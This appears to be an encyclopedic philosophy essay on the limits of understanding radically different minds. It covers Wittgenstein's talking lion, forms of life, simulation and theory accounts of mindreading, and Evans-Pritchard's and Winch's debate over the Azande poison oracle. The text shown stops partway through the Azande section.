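# Shared forms of life and the limits of understanding radically different minds

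## What it means to understand another mind

Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that one mind can understand another only as far as the two share a way of living or of experiencing. Their best-known examples are animals. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that humans cannot imagine a bat's experience. Anthropologists have met the same problem when studying foreign peoples, and psychologists when studying people blind from birth. It has lately come up again for language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text and, usually, to converse. Deciding whether the limit is real requires first defining "understand".

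### Four achievements

Suppose a colleague, Ruth, is terrified of birds. Within a month, the people in her office know that she will cross the road to avoid a pigeon and will turn down the desk by the window. They can predict her, which means saying correctly in advance what she will do, say or report. They can also interpret her, which means knowing what her words or actions mean. When she says "not the courtyard today", they know she means that the gulls are back, and when she shuts the window in July, they know she is keeping birds out. They can do both without knowing what it is like for Ruth when something flaps and her stomach lurches. Someone who knows that has grasped her experience. Her colleagues may also fail to follow her, in the sense that they cannot imagine being frightened of a sparrow and never quite know how to be with her when she is.

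Following someone is the least familiar of the four, and it comes from Wittgenstein's late notes on psychology. He describes a man who gets angry where we see no reason to and stays unmoved by what excites us. Wittgenstein thinks we might learn from experience to foresee this man's reactions and still be unable to follow him, so the trouble is not that he is unpredictable. Schroeder's *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (2018) illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever he hears the word "mattress", and takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing "Jerusalem". The customers could write out this rule and still find him just as baffling.

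Seeing how someone's action makes sense given their aims is not enough to follow them either. It counts here as interpreting, because it is knowing what the action is for. In Schroeder's example, I recognise that a slightly bawdy joke is meant to be funny and know why the speaker made it, but I can't play along because it strikes me as childish. On his account, following someone means being able to think "I could imagine doing the same myself", and he concludes that this takes some basic agreement in taste and morals. The joke supports him on taste, but he seems to ask too much on morals, since plenty of people can imagine flying into a jealous rage that they would condemn in themselves and in anybody else. He also ties following to being at ease with a person, but one is possible without the other. Someone might share an office happily with Ruth for twenty years and never manage to imagine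 minding a sparrow. "Following" can mean finding a person's reactions intelligible enough to imagine having them or being able to get on with that person, so it matters which sense a given argument relies on.

Philosophers of emotion have an idea close to the first of these. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) uses "humane understanding" to mean directly apprehending that another person's emotion is intelligible. She holds that it comes only from empathy, which involves taking the other person's perspective in an emotionally charged way. If she is right, no number of facts about Ruth would provide it.

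Each of the four kinds of understanding can occur without at least one of the others. The bed salesman's customers can predict him without following him. A colleague may know exactly what Ruth means by "I'll try to come to the picnic" without knowing whether she will come. A man terrified of needles plausibly knows what Ruth's kind of terror is like, but he could not say which birds set it off and may find her fear of robins absurd. A childless man can find a mother's panic in a crowd entirely intelligible, and even imagine himself shouting as she does, without knowing what it is like to lose sight of one's own child.

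People can fail to understand one another even when they share a language. Wittgenstein wrote that someone could arrive in a strange country, master its language, and still find the people an enigma. He thought this happened between friends too. *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (Sandis, 2015) discusses a letter of August 1949 in which he told the economist Piero Sraffa that certain people can hardly understand each other, and that the reason lies in the differences between their whole lives. Elizabeth Anscombe, who translated Wittgenstein, wrote that she supposed she knew him well and was very sure that she did not understand him. Sandis takes the barrier in such cases to be psychological, rather than something in the nature of minds. A person may completely see the point of a friend's politics but not of his taste in music.

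### Form of life

When people understand one another easily, they share what Wittgenstein called a *Lebensform*, or "form of life": the activities, reactions and judgments within which a group's words have their use. For example, Hacker (2015) points out in *Forms of Life* that people's agreement that a certain stick is one metre long would amount to nothing unless they also agreed on how to lay it against a plank and read off the length. And if they never got the same result, the practice of measuring would die out. So the agreement that gives "metre" a meaning is an agreement in what people do and in most of what they find when they do it, which Wittgenstein contrasts with agreement in opinions.

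Wittgenstein used the expression "form of life" surprisingly rarely, given how much has been written about it. Hacker finds three uses in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and treats separately the two in the text that editors once printed as the book's second part. Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life and Ways of Living*, counts all five together and adds about twenty from unpublished notes. Sandis counts six by including one manuscript passage. Wittgenstein never defined the expression, and scholars have disagreed for more than half a century about whether it refers to human biology, to a culture, or to both.

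Newton Garver defended the biological reading, on which there is one human form of life and the others belong to dogs, cattle, fish and so on. J. F. M. Hunter had earlier proposed an "organic" account, on which a form of life is a biological characteristic of each individual human. Hacker argues instead that there are many human forms of life, which vary with language, culture and epoch. Part of his evidence is how people count. Going on from 1,000 to 1,001 feels like second nature to anyone who went to school, but some societies were satisfied with "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, many", and nothing in human biology makes our way of continuing the series the natural one.

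Wittgenstein's manuscripts give some support to the cultural reading. Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, traces the expression "form of life" to his 1936 German revision of notes he had dictated in English. In the notes, he imagines a tribe that has no common word for light and dark blue and calls one "Cambridge" and the other "Oxford". He wrote there that to imagine such a language is to imagine a culture, and in the German he replaced "culture" with "form of life". By 1951, though, he was describing certainty as a form of life and as "something animal", and Boncompagni sees a gradual shift over those years from many ways of living towards a single human one. The 1951 remark is weak evidence for that shift, because Wittgenstein immediately added that he had expressed it very badly and probably thought it badly too.

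A third group of readers accepts both readings. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell distinguished a "vertical" sense of the expression, which sets humans apart from other creatures, from a "horizontal" sense, which sets one human society apart from another. Gertrude Conway drew much the same distinction, and Moyal-Sharrock agrees with them that there is one human form of life and, within it, many forms of human life. Against the cultural reading, she argues that things people learn can also be common to the species. Counting systems vary, but every human group acquires some language, and probably every group greets, requests and refuses. Against Garver, she argues that he makes language the mark of the human form of life, and that language brings culture with it. Williams, in *The Human Form of Life*, goes further and denies that the animal and the cultural can be separated at all. A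 metre-stick is clearly a cultural standard, but using one depends on a flexible hand, hand-eye coordination and a body that can bend over.

The combined reading fits the texts best. In one of his five passages on forms of life, Wittgenstein contrasts people, who can hope, with a dog, which cannot expect its master to come the day after tomorrow. The form of life there belongs to human language-users in general. In another, he invites the reader to imagine a people whose language consists only of orders and reports in battle, which makes sense only if humans can live in more than one way.

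The dispute matters because the slogan "no understanding without a shared form of life" means something different on each reading. The biological reading rules out understanding lions but not other humans, while the cultural one threatens to rule out understanding foreigners too. Hacker holds the cultural reading but rejects that outcome, because he thinks people with a little imagination can make sense of number systems and colour vocabularies quite unlike their own. Sandis, drawing on Wittgenstein's pupil Rush Rhees, observes that trying to understand someone is itself a way of entering their life or bringing them into one's own. If people had to share a life in the full cultural sense before they could begin to understand each other, nobody would ever have learned a foreign language from its speakers.

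### What two minds may share

The term "form of life" covers several things that two minds can share separately: a kind of body, with its senses and needs; practices such as marrying, measuring, praying or queuing; and a language. Sandis notes that humans share birth, death, sex, hunger and thirst with other animals, but not marriage or religion. Sharing a language does not guarantee sharing the rest. Modern English speakers share a language with the Elizabethans, yet Hacker denies that they have the same form of life. Sandis cites a joke from the cartoon *Futurama* in which two aliens watch *Friends*, laugh in all the right places, and then wonder, in English, why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five.

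The famous cases differ in what the two sides have in common. The Azande of central Africa, who consulted oracles, had the same kind of body as the Europeans who wrote about them, but a different language and different practices. A person blind from birth lacks one sense but speaks the same language as sighted neighbours and takes part in nearly everything they do. A bat has a sense that humans lack, and has no human language or institutions. Wittgenstein's lion is imagined as able to talk but is otherwise an ordinary lion. Language models have a vast amount of human language but no living body, and it is unclear how much of a practice anyone can learn from its written record.

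These things may also depend on one another. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock, whom Sandis quotes, holds that understanding an alien language requires shared patterns of behaviour, which in turn require shared perceptual capacities, needs and emotions. If so, taking away the body eventually takes away the rest. It is unclear how much of the body is necessary, but people who cannot see learn to talk perfectly well, so not every sense is required.

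### Two ways of working out what someone thinks

Psychologists use the term mindreading for the capacity to work out another person's mental state, such as Ruth's fear from her face. On one account, people do this by simulation, using their own minds as models of the other person's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, a person anticipates how somebody else will solve a problem by solving it herself and then adjusting for obvious differences, such as skill. To simulate Ruth, a colleague imagines something flapping at his own face, lets himself feel alarmed, notices that he wants to get indoors, and ascribes that wish to her. The idea goes back to Hume and Adam Smith on sympathy, and took its modern form in two 1986 papers, by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal. Simulation in this sense is usually deliberate, but according to the same entry,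 the philosopher Alvin Goldman also counts automatic mirroring of another person's state, which he calls "low-level" simulation.

Gordon and Heal were attacking the view that people read minds using a theory. On that view, a person works out another's state from general knowledge about minds, without re-creating the state in herself. This knowledge is mostly tacit, and its central assumption is that beliefs and desires cause people's actions. Stich and Nichols, in *Folk Psychology*, describe this as the received view that the simulationists set out to overturn. A colleague who reads minds this way knows that people with phobias avoid what they fear and that Ruth has a phobia of birds. Having seen pigeons on the front steps, he can conclude that she will come in by the back without feeling any fear himself.

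When a mind is beyond a person's power to imagine, simulation fails before theory does, because it depends on the simulator's own mental capacities. Someone who has never felt fear cannot simulate it, since the usual adjustments can change a simulated fear's strength or object but need a fear to start from. He could still learn from watching Ruth, or from a textbook, when frightened people run and what they say afterwards. With that theory, he might predict her behaviour better than a sympathetic friend who keeps imagining himself in her place. But somebody has to have gathered the theory's generalisations, and if they all came from human beings, even the assumption about beliefs and desires might not hold for a creature built very differently. More observation could make up for that lack of evidence, though it would not give the fearless man a fear to simulate with.

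This suggests, but does not prove, that differences between minds affect the four achievements unequally. Following another mind, in the sense of imagining oneself reacting as it does, seems to be simulation or something very close to it. Prediction can rely on theory alone. Interpretation probably draws on both, and Nagel and his critics disagree about whether any theory could tell a person what an experience is like. The claim that minds must be alike to understand each other therefore needs testing case by case. For the lion, the bat and the language model, the question is which of the four achievements fails, and why, when two minds do not share a body, a practice or a language.

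## Wittgenstein's talking lion

Wittgenstein's remark about the lion is a single sentence, which the current translation of *Philosophical Investigations* (2009) gives as "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." On its own, it looks like a rash claim about animals. The commentator Philippe de Lara thinks Wittgenstein made it ambiguous on purpose, so that it is true, false or nonsensical depending on how one takes it. Schroeder blames the confusion on readers who treat the sentence as an aphorism, and argues that its point is plain when it is read with the remarks around it and its drafts.

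### The sentence and its neighbours

The remark about the lion belongs to a set that earlier editions printed as Part II of the book and the 2009 editors call *Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment*. Wittgenstein wrote most of these remarks between October 1948 and the spring of 1949, and he never finished revising the set. Just before the lion, he asks in what sense other people's minds are hidden. People say that what is internal is hidden from us. Wittgenstein replies that the future is hidden from us too, but an astronomer calculating an eclipse does not think of it that way. He adds that when he sees someone writhing in pain from an obvious cause, he does not think the person's feelings are hidden from him.

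He then turns to people who really are hard to understand. In §325 he describes a traveller who has mastered a strange country's language but still doesn't understand its people. He adds in brackets that the trouble isn't ignorance of what they are saying to themselves, and writes, "We can't find our feet with them." In §326 he takes up the complaint "I can't know what is going on in him" and calls it a picture. Someone who says this makes it clear that he is baffled but doesn't say why. The remark about the lion follows in §327.

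Wittgenstein says more in his drafts about why we could not understand the lion. In manuscript 167, he follows the remark with a second sentence, which Schroeder translates as saying that the lion becomes enigmatic to us "through a certain kind of behaviour". In manuscript 137, later published in *Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology*, the lion remark is §190. In §191 Wittgenstein says that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we wouldn't necessarily understand him, and §192 is about the man who gets angry where we see no reason to. In a July 1948 draft of the remark about the strange country, Englishwomen baffle Europeans.

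These drafts are valuable because the printed order of the remarks may not be entirely Wittgenstein's. The main manuscript of the fragment consists of loose sheets in a folder, and his editors do not know how far he arranged them himself. In manuscript 137, however, the remarks about the lion, the person who expresses everything and the man who gets angry come one after another, so the case for reading them together does not depend on the order of the loose sheets.

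### The picture of looking inside

Schroeder reads Wittgenstein as criticizing the natural idea that a person's thoughts and feelings go on inside her and that understanding her means seeing them. On this view, if she baffles us, something must be preventing us from seeing them.

John Locke applied the same idea to language. He held that words have meaning when mental images accompany them in the speaker's mind. On this view, a hearer understands a word by having the same image. Schroeder gives counterexamples. Two people may both picture an Alsatian when they hear a word, although one takes it to mean "dog" and the other "Alsatian". Someone may picture the same snowy street on hearing "winter", "snow" and "Advent". Very often, a word brings no image to mind.

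Wittgenstein uses an example to suggest that understanding is an ability rather than some inner item richer than an image. A man, B, watches somebody write 1, 5, 11, 19. Suddenly B sees how the series goes, says "Now I can go on!" and continues with 29. He can't have the whole series in mind, because it has no end. He might have a formula in mind, such as n² + n − 1, but people can have a formula in front of them and not know what to do with it. Nobody would find B's new ability by inspecting the words and images that pass through his head.

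Hearing people's thoughts also wouldn't be enough to tell us what they mean. Suppose a friend says "Let's play chess" to someone who knows several regional versions of the game and wonders which one he has in mind. The friend can answer at once, but he didn't run through the rules while speaking, so a listener who heard his every thought still wouldn't know which version he meant. Wittgenstein says that even God, looking into our minds, could not have seen whom we were speaking of. Schroeder explains that God, being omniscient, would know this, but would have to know it some other way. When I say "I meant him", a picture of the man may well come to mind. Wittgenstein compares this picture to an illustration in a story, which means little to anyone who doesn't know the story.

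The lion example is about understanding a whole creature. Wittgenstein says that we wouldn't understand a lion even if it could talk. On this view, hidden thoughts can't be what prevents us from understanding it, because we still wouldn't understand it if it said everything that passed through its mind. A little earlier, in §316, he also imagines people who can read one another's silent speech by watching the larynx, and asks whether they would still be inclined to describe thinking as something done in complete seclusion.

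### Would the lion have a language?

Other readers think the remark is about language. Hans-Johann Glock suggests, as a charitable interpretation, that lions might have a language of complex growls and roars which we could never learn because their form of life and behaviour are so alien to us. The obvious reply is that we should try harder to learn it. *Speaking Lions* (1976) makes this reply jokingly, saying that an English speaker can't understand Basque, Hittite or Old Icelandic either but may have friends who do, and that the only trouble with Lion is that nobody has friends who speak it.

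Glock could answer that learning Basque is possible because Basques eat, trade, point and quarrel much as their visitors do. Wittgenstein says roughly this in §206. He imagines an explorer in a country whose language he does not know at all, and asks when the explorer would say that the people there are giving orders, obeying them or rebelling against them. Wittgenstein says that shared human behaviour is the system of reference by which we interpret an unknown language, so without it the explorer could not begin to interpret what the people say.

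Schroeder thinks §207 rules out Glock's reading. In that section, Wittgenstein imagines people who carry on ordinary human activities while making what sounds like articulate speech. Their activities make sense to us, and if we gag one of them, his actions fall into confusion. But we can't learn to understand the sounds, because they have no regular connection with what the people do. Wittgenstein concludes that there isn't enough regularity for us to call it "language". Schroeder infers that Wittgenstein would not count noises we could not learn to understand as a language, so Wittgenstein cannot have meant that lions might have an unlearnable one. Donald Davidson later reached a similar conclusion about untranslatable languages by a different argument.

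However, §207 does not quite prove this. The people in that country lack any regular connection between sound and action, whereas a lion's roars might be regularly connected with things that lions notice and humans don't, such as how recently a rival passed. A case in §237 is closer. A man runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line while the other point draws a second line, and he keeps changing the opening, apparently with great precision, as if the first line determined each change. Nobody watching can find a regularity in it or learn to do it. Wittgenstein says that here we would "perhaps" say that the line is not a rule, so he is inclined to deny that there is a rule where nobody else can pick up the pattern. But other lions could pick up the pattern in the roars, so this case doesn't refute Glock either.

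The neighbouring remarks provide better evidence against Glock, because language isn't the difficulty in any of them. The traveller in §325 has mastered the language, in the manuscript 167 draft the difficulty is the lion's behaviour, and the person in §191 has expressed everything within him. Schroeder also points out that Wittgenstein wrote that we couldn't understand *ihn*, meaning the lion, rather than its language. This is weak evidence, since people also say "I can't understand him" about someone speaking a language they don't know.

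Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in their commentary on the *Investigations*, go further than Glock. They hold that any form of life open to lions is too far from ours for their noises to count as speech. A lion that talks in a fairy tale, they say, is a human being in the shape of a lion. Schroeder finds this plausible but doubts that it is what Wittgenstein meant. One can mock the idea of time travel by saying that if you could travel back in time, you might just as well be a married bachelor. Saying that if you could travel back in time, you would not be able to reach the eighteenth century would not mock it, because that sounds like a fault in the machine. Wittgenstein's sentence resembles this second example, since it grants that the lion talks and then reports a further failure. The supposition can be impossible and still make sense, as everybody understands "If I were you, I would stop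 smoking".

### Agreement in judgments

Baker and Hacker could still be right about lions, whatever Wittgenstein meant by this sentence. Their view draws on his account of what people must have in common to share a language. In §242 he says that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions. This sounds odd, as he admits, because it seems natural to say that two people mean the same by a word if they accept the same definition of it.

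Two people might both accept that "red" means the colour of a certain scrap of cloth. One of them goes on to call poppies and fire engines red, while the other applies the word to grass, some clouds and one poppy in nine. They agree on the definition but still don't use the word in the same way. In §346 Wittgenstein considers people who disagree like this about colours in general, and asks what would justify calling their words "red" and "blue" colour-words at all.

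A fuller definition would not help. We could add that a thing is red if it matches the cloth, but the two would then have to agree on what matches. Any further explanation would consist of more words or samples, which a learner can always take in more than one way. This is the paradox of §201. Anything a person does will accord with a rule on some interpretation, so interpretations alone can't settle what the rule requires. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that shows in how people apply it.

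Wittgenstein's description of teaching in §208 shows why people must share reactions before they can share meanings. A teacher continues an ornamental pattern, and the pupil does it after him. The teacher influences him by approval, rejection, expectation and encouragement, sometimes letting him go on and sometimes holding him back. For this to work, the pupil must respond to encouragement and rejection roughly as other pupils do, and must find it natural to go on from a few examples as they would. No lesson could supply these tendencies from scratch. If someone asks the pupil why he continues the pattern as he does, he will soon run out of reasons and can say only, "This is simply what I do." Wittgenstein compares this to digging until the spade hits bedrock and turns.

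This can sound as if the majority decides what is true, an objection Wittgenstein raises against himself in §241. He replies that people agree in the language they use, which is not an agreement in opinions. A whole office can add up a column of figures and get it wrong. But their answer can be wrong only because people who add generally get the same results and don't fight over whether someone has followed the rule. He writes in §341 that we would not have our concept of mathematical certainty if mathematicians were constantly convinced that the figures had changed unnoticed or that their memories had failed them.

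Wittgenstein adds that in the case of colour words there are "differences of degree". This counts against Baker and Hacker's position, which treats speech as all or nothing. A lion seeks out water, keeps away from fire and defends its food. A person who watched a talking lion do these things might work out its words for water, fire and food, but still not understand a word that it used only of certain cubs on certain nights. We should expect to interpret some of what such a lion said, and to fail where its reactions were least like our own.

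The traveller in the strange country and his hosts agree in enough of their judgments for him to have mastered their language, yet he still cannot understand them. He must therefore lack something that people can fail to share even when they share meanings.

### A lion that says what it thinks

Schroeder therefore supposes that the lion is ordinary, except that it says its thoughts aloud in words we know. His example is a male that takes over a pride and kills the cubs sired by his predecessor. If you find this behavior strange, hearing the lion announce that he is about to kill the cubs will hardly help you understand it.

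But Schroeder chose an easy case for his argument, a lion that only announces what he is about to do. Suppose the lion instead explained that the females won't mate with him while they are nursing, and that he wants cubs of his own before a stronger male turns up. A listener would then know from hearing his thoughts why he was killing the cubs. She could interpret what he did, but it is much less likely that she could imagine doing it herself.

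Wittgenstein allows that learning a person's thoughts can sometimes help us understand him. Sandis quotes more of the passage in *Last Writings* than Schroeder does, and in the additional lines Wittgenstein imagines a man who behaves as though complicated thoughts were going on in him. If the man recited those thoughts and Wittgenstein saw how they led to his actions, the man would cease to be a riddle to him. So Schroeder goes too far when he says that seeing the inner doesn't provide understanding in either the God remark or the lion remark. In §191 Wittgenstein says only that we wouldn't *necessarily* understand a person who expressed everything within him.

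Hearing someone's thoughts can make their behaviour easier or harder to understand, depending on what the thoughts are. Suppose a man walks round his garden at dusk, knocking on each fence post. If his neighbour hears him muttering "rotten, sound, sound, rotten", she understands what he is doing, because she might check fence posts herself. If he mutters that he is counting the knocks needed to keep the moon up, she knows his thoughts just as well but is more baffled than before.

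Sandis's own account starts from the difference between understanding someone's words and understanding the person. In his example, from Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope*, the Crow chief Plenty Coups said that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened". The words are easy to understand, but Lear thinks Plenty Coups may have meant them literally, in a way that outsiders cannot begin to comprehend. Lear doesn't claim to know whether he did. Frank Linderman had studied American Indians for more than forty years, and his own subject had told him that he had "felt his heart", but he was reluctant to say that he knew much about them.

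Sandis argues that such cases lack a shared life, and he calls the barrier "biographical" rather than metaphysical or even biological. That description fits Wittgenstein and his friend Sraffa, who had talked for years and gradually lost the ability to understand each other, better than it fits the lion. An ordinary lion is strange to us mainly because of its species rather than its life story, though the sociologist Harry Collins's case of a lion cub raised among humans might be different. Sandis treats the lion as the limiting case of a difficulty that people have with one another. This is consistent with Wittgenstein, who discusses the lion after the strange country, but biology becomes harder to leave out as cases approach that limit.

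### Foreseeing and following

Wittgenstein doubts that understanding a person means seeing inside them, and he also doubts the view that might replace it, that understanding means knowing what they will do. In §192 he asks whether unpredictability is what really sets the angry man apart from us, or whether we might learn the man's reactions and still be unable to follow him. He does not argue for an answer.

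Schroeder responds with the example of Mr Lambert, the bed salesman in a 1969 Monty Python sketch. Suppose the young couple who want a bed spend a week in the shop taking notes. They confirm that he puts a bag on his head when he hears "mattress" and takes it off when he hears "Jerusalem". They can use this rule to control him, but they are no closer to understanding him.

Suppose a doctor then tells them that Mr Lambert had an accident as a boy and has reacted to the word in this way ever since. They can now say why he does it, in the sense that an engineer can say why a bridge fell down. Schroeder makes the same point about an alcoholic who keeps drinking after the third glass, knowing that he will regret it. We can investigate the mechanism that drives him and still be unable to see his drinking as reasonable.

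It would be different if Mr Lambert believed that the word brought plaster down from the ceiling and that the hymn made the ceiling safe. Anyone who believed that would cover his head. The couple could then understand why he used the bag, even if they couldn't understand the belief. A longer list of his reactions would never have given them this understanding, because it wouldn't have connected what he does with something they might do themselves.

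But people who act for reasons can still be hard to understand. Schroeder doubts that the Englishwomen who puzzled Wittgenstein were unpredictable or irrational. Presumably they had aims and took sensible steps towards them, and he found their aims or tastes odd. The difficulty can also come from what the observer doesn't know. A child watching a stock exchange can't follow what the traders are doing because their reasons are too complicated. A few years' schooling may fix that, but nobody expects schooling to help with Mr Lambert. When we say that we can't follow someone, we may mean that we haven't yet learned enough, or that the person reacts in ways we can't imagine sharing however much we learn.

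Just after the lion remark, in §§328–329, Wittgenstein separates two ways of knowing what a person will do. He denies that only I can know what I will do. I may say that I am going home at five, and someone else may know better. A colleague who has watched me stay until seven every evening this month has good grounds for her prediction. My own statement expresses my intention and does not rest on my record. If her prediction is wrong, she has misjudged me, whereas if my statement is wrong, I have changed my mind, forgotten, or been interrupted by the telephone. Similarly, someone could predict a foreign people's reactions from their past behaviour without seeing any of those reactions as something she might have intended.

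In §198 of *Last Writings*, Wittgenstein says that to call a man incomprehensible to me means that I cannot relate to him as to others. The test here is whether I can deal with the man, whereas in §192 it was whether I could follow his reactions. Both senses of "following" therefore have some basis in his notes. Mr Lambert fails both tests. His customers could do business with him by asking for something soft to put on a bed frame, but having to pick their words like that is what it means to be unable to relate to him as to others. Sandis points out that "as to others" implies that there are other people whom I do understand, so nobody could find everyone an enigma in this sense.

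### Watching lions and talking to them

Field biologists have objected that Wittgenstein knew too little about animals. Schroeder cites Marc Bekoff, who studies animal behaviour, as a critic who considers the remark uninformed. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes a similar complaint that lions and many other animals do communicate, that we can learn much of what they are saying if we make the effort, and that Wittgenstein might have agreed if he had gone out and watched some.

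Schroeder replies that the lion was only an example of a creature that struck Wittgenstein as alien, and that anyone who finds lions intelligible should think of another animal. He quotes an earlier comment by Sandis that Wittgenstein was as little interested in lions as Nagel was in bats. This reply defends Wittgenstein but understates how much the biologists understand. Someone who has watched lions for years can predict much of what they do, and she knows that a certain growl over a carcass means "keep off". She may even understand why a lioness charges at an intruder near her cubs. If that understanding does not extend to a male killing cubs, then lions are only partly intelligible, as one would expect if shared reactions come in degrees.

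Researchers have learned a lot about sperm whale calls without learning what the calls mean. The whales exchange short bursts of clicks called codas. Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas recorded in the eastern Caribbean. They found that codas vary in rhythm, in tempo, in small changes of duration that whales copy from one another during an exchange, and in whether they include an extra click. They counted 143 frequently used combinations of these features, whereas researchers had previously defined 21 types of coda. Gašper Beguš and colleagues have also reported vowel-like differences in the sound of the clicks. Some codas carry information about who is calling. But neither team has translated an exchange between whales, and a catalogue of sounds could not do that by itself. As the case in §207 suggests,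 researchers would also need to find regular connections between particular codas and what the whales are doing, which is hard to observe in animals that spend most of their lives far below the surface.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the opposite objection. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he wrote that we would understand a talking lion just fine, but that it would teach us little about other lions because its mind would be so different from theirs. He agrees with Baker and Hacker that a lion with a language would no longer be much like a lion. Schroeder's reading requires the lion to stay as it is and merely say its thoughts aloud, but Dennett denies that a lion could gain speech without changing in other ways.

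Wittgenstein's own views give Dennett some support. He held that only creatures who have mastered a language can hope. If so, a lion that acquired a language would also acquire new thoughts, and what it told us would not be what ordinary lions think. Wittgenstein's account of agreement in judgments also supports Dennett, because the lion would have to share many human reactions before its words could mean what ours do.

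Dennett's argument makes it likely that we could interpret the lion's words, but it doesn't follow that we would understand the lion in every sense. Mr Lambert speaks perfect English, and his customers can interpret most of what he says but still can't follow him. The objection also doesn't affect the example of the traveller in the strange country. His hosts had a language before he arrived, so he doesn't have to wonder whether speech has changed them, and he still can't find his feet with them.

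## Zande oracles and the idea of an untranslatable language

Wittgenstein's traveller, who has mastered a strange country's language and still can't find his feet there, is imaginary, but anthropologists visit unfamiliar countries as part of their work. The British anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard spent about twenty months between 1926 and 1930 among the Azande, who live around the present border between South Sudan and the Congo. He learned their language, and in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) he described how they settled important questions by giving poison to chickens. In 1964 the British philosopher Peter Winch, who drew heavily on Wittgenstein, argued that Evans-Pritchard had partly misunderstood what he saw. Philosophers have discussed the case so often that Sharrock's *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality* begins with a colleague's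 protest against Wittgensteinians who "endlessly witter on about the Azande".

### Questions for the poison oracle

The Azande blamed most misfortunes on witchcraft, although they also knew about ordinary causes. Evans-Pritchard describes a potter who picks the right clay, kneads out the grit and abstains from sex on the night before he digs. If his pots crack in the fire anyway, he blames witchcraft, whereas a careless potter's cracked pots are his own fault. In a better-known example, an old granary collapses on the people sitting under it. Everybody knows that termites had eaten the supports and that the people were there for the shade. *Witchcraft and selfcraft* gives the sufferer's question as "Why me, why now?", and witchcraft answers it by explaining why the granary fell while those particular people were underneath.

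He will also want to know who the witch is, and for that he needs an oracle. The most trusted one used *benge*, a red powder that Azande made from a forest creeper. It is poisonous, but some fowls survive a dose. The men who handled it had to keep taboos beforehand, including several days without sex. They consulted it away from their homes, often at the edge of the fields, to keep the matter secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, in which a man named Bandutua sits on the ground, holding a fowl by the beak and pouring liquid *benge* into it. The questioner sits nearby and talks to the poison.

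Suppose a husband suspects a neighbour of sleeping with his wife. The operator mixes the powder with water and doses a fowl. The questioner then sets out the case to the poison inside the bird, telling it to kill the fowl if the neighbour is guilty and to spare it if he is innocent. The fowl dies. A serious matter requires a second test, so the operator doses another fowl and the questioner reverses the instruction, telling the poison to spare this bird if the first verdict was true. If the second fowl lives, the neighbour is found guilty. He would have been cleared if the first had lived and the second had died. If both die or both live, the results contradict each other and there is no verdict.

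An outsider who thinks the poison kills at random should expect many contradictions. If each fowl dies with probability *p*, independently of the other, the two tests agree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than a half. With a poison that kills seven birds in ten, 42 per cent of double tests would produce a verdict.

When Azande met contradictory verdicts, they could explain them by saying that someone had gathered the wrong creeper, broken a taboo or kept the poison too long, that a witch had interfered, or that the ghosts were angry. Evans-Pritchard thought that this protected the whole system from being disproved by experience, because a failure in one part only confirmed another. Hanson's *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes a passage in which Evans-Pritchard wrote that Azande had a stock of mystical ideas to explain why any given rite might fail.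 Still, the Azande did not trust every batch of poison. They might test a new one by asking it whether the questioner was going to spear the moon that day. If the fowl died, meaning yes, the poison was no good.

Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of *benge* for his household and neighbours and ran his affairs by its verdicts, which he said was as satisfactory a way of running his home as any other he knew. He had a practical reason, since nobody would willingly travel with him unless the oracle had approved the journey. But he also began to explain misfortunes by witchcraft as spontaneously as his hosts did, and he later recalled that he often had to make an effort to stop himself. Many years later he wrote that while he lived among the Azande he had, in a way, believed in witchcraft as they did, although he rejected the idea in his own culture. In the 1937 book he had written that witches, as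 the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist.

So he could interpret what people said at a consultation and predict what they would do about a verdict, though not which birds would die. He could also follow them in both senses that Wittgenstein's notes allow, since he got on with them and found himself reacting as they did. But we can't tell from his case whether he could have followed them without half believing what they believed.

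### Winch's complaint

Winch agreed with much of this. As Mounce (1973) explains in an article that shares the title of Winch's, "Understanding a Primitive Society", Winch and Evans-Pritchard both rejected the view that people who practise magic reason badly. For example, Evans-Pritchard pointed out that most Europeans who put rain down to the weather have never investigated it. They accept what people around them accept, and so do people who think that magic can bring rain.

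Winch objected to the next step, where Evans-Pritchard says that the scientific view of the world agrees with reality and the magical view does not. Winch's worry was about the test Evans-Pritchard used, and *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) doubts that his complaint was quite that Evans-Pritchard disagreed with the Azande about witches. Winch thought that people learn what counts as real, and how to check it, within practices such as doing experiments or praying. Evans-Pritchard had treated the scientist's way of checking as a test that stands outside every practice. According to Lerner's *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006), Winch's charge was that Evans-Pritchard judged magic as if it were technology and witchcraft as if it were science.

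Winch's best evidence is a contradiction that Evans-Pritchard himself noticed. Azande hold that witchcraft is a substance in the belly, which an autopsy can reveal and which sons inherit from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. A clan is a line of men descended from men, so one positive autopsy should make every man in the clan a witch, and one negative autopsy should clear them all. After a few dozen autopsies, everyone would be a witch, no one would be, or the results would conflict. Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. In practice they suspected only a known witch's close relatives on his father's side. Evans-Pritchard explained that they had no theoretical interest in the subject and that nothing in their lives forced them to confront the problem.

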